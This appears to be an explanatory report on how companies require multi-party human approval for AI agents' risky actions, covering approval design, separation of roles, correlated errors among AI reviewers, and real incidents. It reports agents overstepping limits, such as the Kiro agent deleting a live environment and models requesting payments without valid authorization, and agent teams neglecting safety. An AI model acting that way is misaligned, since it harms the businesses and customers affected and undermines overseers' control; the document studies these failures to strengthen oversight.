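Five database administrators who each spend half an hour a day on approvals have 2.5 hours between them. If each request needs two approvals and each approver takes 6.4 minutes to read it, they can handle 11 requests a day. The shop's agents raise 200 a day, so about 19 in 20 have to be handled without two approvals.

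A longer list would be a poor use of approvers' time even if the company hired enough people to read it. Suppose 1 request in 100 is bad and a second approver raises the catch rate from 66.3% to 77.7%, as the second nurse did in the simulation trial. Over 10,000 requests, the second approver would spend 1,067 hours reading and stop about 11 more bad ones, or about 94 hours for each. If better sorting shortened the list so that 1 request in 10 was bad, each extra catch would take about 9 hours.

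Standing approvals also save time, because a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it run without further approval. AWS recommends limiting each one to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, keeping it revocable, and either excluding high-risk actions or making reviewers reconfirm them regularly. It advises against ever approving all future actions of one type. The reviewer has to imagine the bad cases instead of seeing them, so standing approvals suit restarting a named test server much better than issuing refunds. Approving a whole plan instead of each command saves time too, but the approvers then know less about what will run.

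### What existing products put behind approval

*Set up two-party approvals*, documentation from the payments company Stripe, lists the actions for which a business can require approval. They include changing a bank account, inviting an administrator, creating a refund, and changing an approval rule. Stripe also supplies default rules for access keys that a business has tagged as belonging to an agent. These rules cover refunds, cancelled subscriptions, outbound payments and transfers, payouts, and currency conversions. The business can loosen or delete them. It can also block an action outright, which corresponds to "never".

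Stripe counts the requester as one of the two parties, so its rules provide only one approver. On an account with only one team member, the owner can still require approval for the agent's actions, because Stripe treats the agent's key as an independent actor. This lets the owner catch the agent's mistakes but provides no check on the owner.

*Multi-party Approval*, from the cloud data company Snowflake, covers operations such as turning off multi-factor authentication, granting administrator roles, changing encryption keys and altering network rules. It also covers changes to how long Snowflake keeps old data, which determines how long a customer can recover a deleted table. It doesn't cover deleting a table. Protecting the recovery period instead of each deletion keeps the list short without leaving the data exposed.

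Every Snowflake policy must also include a rule that protects the policy itself. Otherwise, if deleting something took three approvals but changing the policy took only one, a single administrator could change the policy and then make the deletion alone. Snowflake therefore advises customers to make this rule at least as strong as the others. The rule rightly also covers resetting an approver's password and changing the single sign-on settings that determine who can log in as an approver. Stripe offers a similar rule for changes to approval rules, but businesses must turn it on themselves.

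Snowflake requires two approvals by default, but a requester who is on the approver list can supply one of them, so only one other person has to approve. A customer who wants approval from two people besides the requester must turn off self-approval.

AWS publishes two sets of approval tiers for agents, and they differ on small changes. Its security guidance lets agents read freely, sends low-risk changes to one reviewer, and requires stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and external communications. A company can decide whether that stricter approval takes one reviewer or several. AWS's reliability guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, lets low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones, and requires approval only for high-risk or irreversible ones. The reliability tiers make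 better use of reviewers' limited time, because an agent may make hundreds of small reversible changes a day, and the security guidance itself warns that sending everything to reviewers leads to rubber-stamping.

### Splitting, and limits on the total

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. An employee who may spend up to $5,000 without a signature can buy a $9,000 machine on two invoices, so purchasing auditors look for such pairs. Agents can split work without meaning to evade the threshold. Many software tools handle one order or one batch of records at a time, so the harness receives a large job as a long series of small ones.

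Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds above $500. An agent that misreads the returns policy, or follows a fraudster's instructions, could issue forty refunds of $490 and pay out $19,600 with no approval at all. A cumulative limit prevents this. With a threshold *T* for single actions and a limit *C* on the total over a period, a request for amount *a* needs approval if

$$a > T \quad \text{or} \quad S + a > C$$

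where *S* is the total that has already run without approval during the period. With *C* at $2,000 a day, the first four refunds run and the fifth waits, because it would bring the total to $2,450.

The spending total should cover the last 24 hours, not the calendar day. Otherwise an agent could spend $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. The total should also include all the company's agents, since ten agents with separate $2,000 limits could pay out $20,000. For actions that do not involve money, the company can count deleted records, emailed customers or new permissions in the same way.

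Stripe lets a business require approval based on the amount of a refund and the number of requests in a period. Together, these conditions loosely cap the total that can go out without review. If approval starts at $500 or at the twenty-first refund in a day, that total is at most $10,000 a day. The business has to join the conditions with "or". If it chooses "and", forty refunds of $490 can go out without review because none of them reaches $500. Only one active rule can apply to a given action, so adding a second rule cannot fix this.

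Cumulative limits can delay legitimate actions on busy days. After a product recall, hundreds of honest refunds would reach the limit by mid-morning and the rest would queue. An approver could raise the limit to a stated figure, for that day and the recalled product only. Limits also miss harm that comes from a sequence of different actions, such as shortening how long backups are kept one day and deleting a database the next. Sorting therefore has to treat any action that makes a deletion harder to undo as seriously as the deletion itself.

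### Absent approvers and emergencies

When nobody answers a request, the system can refuse it, pass it to someone else or let it run. Refusal is the best default for consequential actions. If unanswered requests were allowed to run, an attacker could get one through by sending it when approvers are away, such as on a public holiday. But refusal can also do harm by delaying an urgent action, such as one that would close a leak. AWS recommends passing the request to secondary reviewers or falling back to a safe default, and notes in its security guidance that this default is typically to block the action.

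Stripe's approval requests expire after 14 days. Snowflake's expire after three days by default, and Snowflake advises a period of one to three days. A long period gives travelling approvers time to respond and saves people from resubmitting requests. But agents work in minutes, and by the time an approver opens a two-week-old request to rebuild a database, the situation has probably changed. A few hours would suit most agent requests better than either product's default.

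Having more eligible approvers also reduces delay. If each approver has a 70% chance of being available, independently of the others, enough people are available 49% of the time under a 2-of-2 rule and 97% under a 2-of-5 rule. Snowflake ends a request at the first rejection, so a refused requester cannot collect approvals from the other approvers. However, this also lets one overcautious or malicious approver stop any request.

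Letting absent approvers delegate to a deputy reduces the number of trained approvers needed. Delegation goes wrong when the deputy knows less about the system, or is already an approver and casts both votes. The six agencies would stop AI agents from delegating unless someone has approved the delegation, or it has both an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Both conditions also make sense for people, as does a ban on delegating to the requester.

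An emergency override lets an action run without the usual approvals. Snowflake controls the override itself, so a customer has to open a formal ticket with its support staff when all approvers are unavailable, a faulty policy has locked out the administrators, or a security incident cannot wait. An attacker inside the customer's systems therefore cannot use the override directly. The drawbacks are that the customer has to wait for the support staff and that someone might deceive them. A company could instead give one senior person an override that alerts every approver, expires within an hour and leads to a review the next day. This is faster, but people in a hurry will use it for things that aren't emergencies, and the review cannot undo damage such as a deleted database.

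NIST's dual-authorization control used to exempt cases where public or environmental safety needed an immediate response, in wording that Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces. The current version asks organisations to weigh the risk instead. For agents, a company can avoid much of the conflict between requiring several approvals and responding quickly if it requires them only for starting an action, not for stopping one. NIST, NSA and CISA call for mechanisms that rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, and one person should be able to use those without asking anyone. Overriding the approval requirement is then necessary only when an emergency calls for a destructive action. Those cases are rare enough that the company can keep a second approver on call for them, and the agent itself should never be able to invoke the override.

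### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act contains a narrow two-person requirement. Article 14(5), as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An AI reviewer cannot be one of the two, because the law specifies "natural persons". An agent would therefore need two people's confirmation before barring a visitor from a stadium because of a face match, but Article 14(5) would not require it before the agent deleted the shop's database.

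The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do a person the most damage in these areas, so the exception removes much of the protection. Separation of duties is also optional. Recital 73, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and both to work for the same organisation.

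The requirement does not apply until 2 December 2027, under an amending law of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Recent government guidance on agents is broader but not binding. The American practices of October 2026 are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though their introduction notes that they may also apply to companies deploying them. They recommend limiting each agent's access to what its task needs. This also shortens the list of actions that need approval, because nobody has to review an action the agent cannot take. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice in August 2026. According to digit.fyi, it distinguishes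 people who approve actions beforehand from people who watch and can intervene. For higher-risk uses, it recommends human oversight alongside software-enforced controls, with named individuals or groups responsible for what the agent does.

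## Choosing approvers and separating them from the requester

Once a company knows which of its agents' actions need several approvals, it has to decide who may give them. An approver's knowledge matters, since a manager who has never restored a backup is poorly placed to judge a database rebuild. The approver's connection to the request also matters, and is easy to overlook when an agent makes the request.

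### Five roles

A sensitive action involves five roles: the requester, the agent, the approvers, the executor that runs an approved command, and the auditor who reads the record afterwards. At the online shop, these could be the night-shift engineer, the AI agent, two database administrators, a small program with permission to delete databases, and someone in the finance team who reviews the log for an hour each month.

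The requester and the agent count as one party. Each of the other roles needs a party of its own for the same action, because these combinations leave gaps:

| One party is both | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Requester and approver | People approve their own requests |
| Agent and approver | The model that made a mistake also checks for it |
| Agent and executor | The agent can run the command without approval |
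| Approver and executor | The approver can run something the others never approved |
| First and second approver | One person supplies both votes |
| Auditor and any other role | Auditors review their own work |

Separating these roles takes fewer people than it seems to, because the executor can be software and the auditor is needed only occasionally. But anyone who can reprogram the executor effectively holds that role too. If one of the shop's database administrators maintains the program that runs deletions, that administrator should not approve deletions.

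*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the agent should not also be the executor. The researchers gave language models tasks that required signed authorization, such as paying a reimbursement, and in some trials the authorization was invalid. Two of the models, Nemotron and Llama, still asked for the action in 52.1% and 54.2% of those trials. None of these actions ran, because the researchers had built the payment tool to check the signatures itself and block invalid requests. The experiment measured how often the models would have gone ahead without that check.

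The requester can be unclear when an alert starts an agent or one agent hands a task to another. The company then has to trace the chain back to a person, such as the engineer who set up the alert, and exclude that person and every agent in the chain from approving. If several people directed the agent in a shared chat, all of them are requesters.

### Why the requester's approval is not a second opinion

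An agent works from what its requester tells it, so a requester who also approves the agent's plan may miss their own mistakes. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a fault, believes that last night's backup ran, and tells the agent so. The agent bases its plan on this, and the engineer then reads a plan that seems to confirm it. The engineer also has a reason to approve quickly, because they want the fault fixed before their shift ends. And anyone who steals the engineer's login can both instruct the agent and approve its plan.

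The requester should still read the proposal first, because they can catch the agent's mistakes. The engineer asked for a faster database and never suggested deleting it, so they might well stop the deletion if they read the plan. But requesters can't serve as a check on their own mistakes, so a company that requires two approvals should get both from other people.

GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code, applies this principle to its coding agent, Copilot. Programmers propose changes in pull requests, which colleagues review before anyone merges them into the shared code. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot for a change can review the resulting pull request, but their approval does not count towards the approvals the repository requires, so another reviewer has to approve it. Without this rule, the requester could approve the change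 as though a colleague had written it, because Copilot would be listed as the author.

Reviewers can also become requesters during a review. GitHub lets a reviewer ask Copilot for changes by leaving a comment, or add code to the pull request directly. A reviewer who does either has helped write the change, so a strict company would have someone else approve the final version.

### The Kiro outage, from both sides

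In December 2025, an Amazon engineer's AI agent took down a system that customers used, and the company and the *Financial Times* disagree about why. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, relays the newspaper's account. Engineers at Amazon's cloud business let the coding agent Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete the environment and rebuild it. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon had treated the agent as an extension of its operator and given it the same permissions. The changes didn't need a second person's approval, though such changes normally would. Employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool.

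Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". It also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting.

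The two accounts differ much more over blame than over the mechanism. In both, an agent's permissions were too broad. Kiro's default is to ask for approval from the developer using it, who is also the requester, so it would not have provided a second opinion either. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, which is a good reason to enforce approval where the command runs, whichever tool issues it.

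After the incident, Amazon introduced safeguards that included "mandatory peer review for production access". Peer review catches user errors too, so adopting it does not concede that AI was at fault, although The Decoder found it hard to reconcile safeguards added only after the incident with Amazon's claim that this was simply user error. What the peer reviews matters more, because if a colleague approves only the engineer's access to the live system, the agent can still issue a deletion that the colleague never sees.

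A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* relayed a report that experienced staff would have to review AI-assisted code changes before approval. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and told Canadian Occupational Safety that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. But Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon may have tightened review of critical changes without making a rule specifically about AI, which would fit both its denial and the documents.

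A rule for "AI-assisted" changes would be hard to enforce anyway. Amazon says that AI-written code caused none of the March incidents and that only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. An engineer who reads advice and then types the command leaves little trace of the AI's role. Basing the approval requirement on what the command does avoids this problem.

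### When an AI system may count as an approver

In September 2026, GitHub introduced an option to count an AI review as an approval. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, but the assessment alone does not count as an approval. Administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the required number, though this option is off by default. They can control it for the whole enterprise, an organisation within it, or a single repository, and can limit which files Copilot may approve. If somebody adds code after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

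The most useful of these controls limits which files Copilot can approve changes to. A company could let Copilot approve corrections to documentation but require a person to approve changes to automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets. Before turning the option on, the company should test whether Copilot can approve its own pull requests. If it can, and the repository requires only one approval, an engineer could merge a change that no other person has read.

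Whether an AI system should count as the second approver depends on what the company wants from the second approval. An AI reviewer can help catch mistakes, and it reads the two-hundredth request of the day as thoroughly as the first. It can help stop a dishonest requester only if the requester cannot edit its instructions, choose which reviewer gets the request, or resubmit until it approves. It cannot provide accountability, because a company cannot discipline a model, so a named person has to answer for appointing it and for the kinds of request it may approve. An AI reviewer also cannot replace either person under NIST's or the EU's two-person rules.

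### How often different models make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent or the other reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random guessing would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

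Models from different companies can also make very similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Later studies have estimated how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the usual estimate is

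$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of votes from nine judges falls from nine when their votes are uncorrelated to one when they are perfectly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models how pairs of sentences were logically related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same measure for 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models by asking which of two AI responses was better.

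| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading and 5 small open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

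The three models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The studies disagree about whether using models from different companies helps. *SynthAVE* found error correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers. Both found that giving the same model a different prompt makes little difference, so a company that runs one model twice, as "security reviewer" and "operations reviewer", should not expect two independent opinions.

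Most of these researchers judged panels by majority vote, with discouraging results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure matters because multi-party sign-off often requires every approver to agree, so a single dissenter can stop a bad request.

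Requiring unanimity can mean refusing many sound requests, as Kohli's data illustrate. All nine models were right on only 290 of 1,000 questions. They were all wrong on 51, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. If these had been approval requests, a unanimous rule would have refused about 70% of the sound ones and let through about 5% of the bad ones. The questions were sentence puzzles, so the exact figures will not carry over to agent actions, but the trade-off will.

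A strong second approver can be less useful than a weak one if its errors are correlated with the first approver's. The leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong on an average of 11% of comparisons. Given the average correlation between their errors, two of them would both be wrong on about 5.5% of comparisons, compared with 1.2% if their errors were independent. The small open-weight models were wrong on 34%, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, so a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8%. The weak model would refuse far too many sound requests to have a veto, so it would make more sense to let its objections send a request to a person.

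The agent's own model also matters when choosing a reviewer. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. If the shop's agent assumes that a recent backup exists because one usually does, a reviewer built on the same model is likely to accept the assumption. Separately, agents may favour one another.

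A company therefore needs a way to choose models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried using file compression. If two models' responses share many patterns, a compression program can shorten them more when it processes them together. The researchers adjusted for patterns due only to character frequency. Among 38 models, the pairs whose writing differed most shared 48% fewer errors beyond chance than the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the responses showed almost no such difference. The overall association was modest, so the method is better for making a shortlist than for the final choice. To choose from the shortlist, the company can give each pair a set of its own past bad requests and count how many both models approve.

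Using human approvers is another way to vary the errors. By Kohli's measure, human annotators' mistakes overlapped less than the models' did, although the comparison favours people because their majority view defined the right answer. Checkers that are not language models can help too. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service that Amazon's cloud business announced in preview on 1 December 2026. Customers define limits for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to verify that the agents will stay within them. Amazon presents this as a way to avoid waiting for a person to review each decision. A rule that blocks any deletion unless a test restore has succeeded in the last 24 hours would catch the stale backup every time, however persuasive the agent was. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and proving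 that an agent obeys it does not show that the rule is right.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Even agents that would act carefully on their own may leave problems to others in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. The main task was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Teams wrote programs that missed more cases to save money than those written by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With two older models, the difference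 was five points or less.

Adding reviewers did not consistently bring teams back to the level of a single agent, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In some teams, no coder could finish a piece of work until a reviewer had approved it. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and review by the project manager.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had a model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often than single agents, and the three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They may not have caused that much of it, because the researchers observed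 the behaviours and did not assign them.

Two changes worked better. In one, the project manager named a coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. In the other, the project manager wrote out the system's safety requirements in a document before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points. For the second task, a news recommender, the score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

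| Change | More sepsis cases caught | Less misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Both | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The lead's effect on the recommender was too small to distinguish from zero. Even on the sepsis task, it varied widely, from about 79 points with Mythos Preview to zero with the oldest model. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may respond differently. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not work reliably, so reminding all of a company's approvers to be careful may not work reliably either.

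One lesson for sign-off is to name a lead approver who answers for the whole action. Otherwise, a database administrator may check the command and a security engineer the permissions, while each assumes the other has checked the backup. The lead should be able to refuse a request and demand evidence. If they edit the request, they have helped write it, and somebody else should take their place as approver. The safety lead in the experiment could rewrite other agents' work, and nobody has tested whether a lead without that power works as well. Naming a lead could also increase social loafing among the other approvers, so they still need individual feedback.

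### Testing whether approvers are really separate

A company can check whether two approvers are separate by looking for a single event that would produce both approvals. The easiest such event to check for is a stolen or misused credential. A 2-of-3 rule keeps out an attacker who controls one signer, but Zhu and colleagues point out that this holds only if the signers do not share credentials. If one employee on the company's help desk can reset any administrator's login and hardware key, that employee can supply both approvals. An engineer who can edit the instructions of two AI reviewers can do the same. The company should therefore list everyone who can create, reset or reconfigure an approver, as well as the approvers themselves.

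A manager who wants the database rebuilt could also get both approvals with one instruction if both administrators report to that manager. This is tolerable for routine repairs, since requiring approvers from separate departments would slow them down. For actions that a manager might want for bad reasons, such as making a large payment or deleting records, at least one approver should report to someone else. In a very small company everyone reports to the owner, so an independent approver may have to come from outside, perhaps from the company's accountants or its hosting provider.

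Approvers' reliance on the same information is harder to notice. In Amazon's March incident, a second engineer who consulted the same outdated wiki would probably have agreed with the first. Signatures do not help, because software can verify that two people signed a claim but not that the claim is true. A company can check for this by asking approvers, after a decision, what they looked at. If both relied on the agent's summary, the second approval was not an independent check. The company could instead have one administrator check the last successful test restore while the other checks how many orders have arrived since then.

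Finally, both approvers may have the same reason to say yes. An engineer whose project is waiting for the repair has much the same incentive as the requester, and so does a contractor who gets paid when the job is finished. AI reviewers can acquire a similar bias if the team that runs them keeps adjusting their instructions after complaints about refusals. The company should ask what each approver would lose by refusing, and who can change or replace an approver that refuses too often.

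Approvers can pass all these tests and still know too little to judge the action. An accountant may have no stake in the database repair but may not know what the command does. For most consequential actions, it is sensible to pair an approver who knows the system well with one from outside the team who knows enough to ask for evidence, such as proof that the backup works.

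## Giving approvers enough context to judge the request

A competent approver with no stake in the outcome can read an honest request and still be unable to tell that it is a mistake. This happened at Citibank in August 2020, when three people let through a payment of nearly $900 million that should have been $7.8 million.

### Two mistaken payments at Citi

Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and had to send the lenders some interest. According to the federal court in New York that tried the later dispute over the mistaken payment, the easiest way to send the interest in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal, the sum still owed, to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. The bank's manual required staff to fill in three fields to do this, but they filled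 in only one.

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" review because three people looked at each payment, one to prepare it and two to approve it. A contractor entered the payment, and a second contractor checked his entries. The final approver, a Citibank manager, received an email saying that the principal was set to go to the wash account, and replied that it looked good. All three believed that setting one field was enough to keep the principal in the bank.

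The manager's review added nothing because he checked the same setting against the same wrong idea of what it did. Flexcube displayed a warning that money was about to leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount, and everyone expected the interest to go out anyway.

Citibank discovered the error the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the trial court ruled that they could keep it. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that Citibank would have lost that money if the ruling had stood. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022.

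In April 2024, Citi staff made a much larger mistake that did no lasting damage. They credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), relaying a *Financial Times* report, says a payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee caught the payment 90 minutes after it was posted, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed it several hours later. The bank called it an inputting error and said such a large transaction would not have gone through anyway, according to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*.

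The first two employees were looking at the payment, while the third was looking at its effect on the bank's balances, where an extra $81 trillion is hard to overlook. The third may have been no more careful than the other two. In the Revlon case, nobody looked at the total leaving the bank until the money was gone.

A company can often show approvers the effect of an action before it happens. A preview listing the total going to Revlon's lenders would have shown nearly $900 million, when the staff expected $7.8 million. Noticing the effect afterwards, as Citi did in 2024, would not bring back a deleted database.

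### Missing facts, missing knowledge and missing time

Approvers can lack facts about the action, knowledge of the system it touches, or time to think, and each problem needs a different remedy. The Citibank manager did not know how Flexcube worked, and another hour with the same email probably would not have helped him. He could have learned about the three fields, or the bank could have shown him the total, which would have exposed the mistake even to someone who had never heard of the fields.

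*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people review an AI agent's work. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 undetected defects for which the researchers had results.

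| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it after reading the code | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the reviewer did not have the evidence that would have revealed the defect. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. If the request had included that test, even a weak programmer could have seen the problem.

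The remaining failures are harder to prevent by giving approvers more facts. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six were beginners and seven were advanced. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, so knowledge of the system seems to matter more than familiarity with agents. Similarly, experienced nurses gained more from a second check than junior nurses did. A company can choose approvers who have restored a database before, let the others practise on a test copy, and put the relevant line of the manual beside the field it explains.

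General warnings about agents are a poor substitute for context about the specific request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, found that 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. These developers were more likely than the rest to approve actions without close review (adjusted odds ratio 2.76, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The survey cannot establish causation, and knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. But the results don't support the idea that warning approvers about past incidents will make them read requests more closely.

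Lack of time is the hardest shortage to measure. In the programming experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have helped participants catch the defects they missed. Approvers who are short of time need fewer requests, reserved hours for reading them, and the important facts at the top of each one.

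Approvers also need a way to say that they cannot judge a request. Participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a company cannot count on approvers to notice when they are unable to judge. Some will notice, though, and offering them only "approve" and "refuse" pushes them to guess. A third answer, "I cannot tell", should hold the action and record what information is missing.

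### A request form for the database

Both versions of the form below describe the same request, made at 03:00 on 5 December, to rebuild the online shop's database. By then, the nightly backup had failed three times without anyone noticing.

| Field | Filled in badly | Filled in well |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Rebuild the orders database | Delete the database "orders" on the production server, then restore the backup from 02:00 on 2 December |
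| What changes | Queries return to normal speed | All data returns to its state at 02:00 on 2 December; the shop is offline for about 40 minutes |
| What cannot be undone | Data will be restored from the latest backup | The loss of 2,870 orders placed since that backup, which exist nowhere else |
| Who is affected | Customers, during a short outage | The 2,614 customers who placed those orders, and the warehouse, which has yet to ship 1,900 of them |
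| Alternatives considered | Two smaller repairs, which failed | Two smaller repairs, which failed; not tried: rebuilding beside the old database and keeping the old copy |
| Result of a dry run | Passed with no errors | A test restore took 38 minutes and produced a copy with 2,870 fewer orders than the live database |
| Facts from systems other than the agent | Backup service: backup scheduled nightly at 02:00 | Backup service: last success 2 December, failures on 3, 4 and 5 December; live database: orders counted at 02:55 today |

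Everything in the middle column is true. The dry run passed because it only tested whether the commands were valid, and the backup service schedules a backup every night. Two administrators could read the whole form, find nothing wrong, approve the request and lose three days of orders. With the right-hand column, either of them would probably refuse within a minute or ask for the version that keeps the old copy.

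The harness should fill in the exact action in the approval request, because a summary can hide the part that matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, notes that people who approve a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its commands. In an experiment reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on the group, participants could edit the plan, correct individual actions, do both or do neither. In one travel task, the plan was perfect but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the instructions. The outcome was right for 22% to 23% of participants who could correct individual actions, compared with 3% to 6% of those who could not.

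Participants also trusted bad plans. On the three tasks with flawed plans, their trust matched the plan's quality only 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the task and the group. Letting participants edit helped with one badly flawed plan but made all three perfect plans slightly worse on average. This is a reason to have approvers send a request back with a question instead of rewriting it. Another is that approvers who rewrite a request become its co-authors and lose their independence.

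The other fields should also come from outside the agent wherever possible, with the source and time beside each fact. The backup service can supply the time of its last successful backup, and the database can supply the order count. The agent may have to write the list of alternatives, since the list depends on what it tried. It may also have made choices it never mentions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether separate monitoring systems can find such unreported assumptions and departures from instructions, and locate evidence a person can check. A company could add a monitor's findings to the form, labelled as another model's work.

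A full dry run is not always possible. An email to 80,000 customers can't be fully tested without sending it, but the harness can count the recipients and show the finished message. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends preferring drafts, dry runs and staged execution where these are available. The shop might stage the email by sending it to 100 customers first and waiting an hour. A dry run also takes computing capacity and time, 38 minutes in the example, which is another reason to keep the list of actions needing several approvals short.

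If nobody can establish what an action would destroy, the form should say "unknown". An empty field is easy to skip, and a harness that accepts "not applicable" will soon receive it on every form. (The form must also match the command that finally runs, which takes separate controls.)

### Whether explanations help people judge

Agents usually include an explanation with a request. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect people who cannot easily check an answer themselves. The researchers recruited 125 people with a high-school education and randomly assigned them to five groups of 25. Each participant saw eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI model's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment of an answer.

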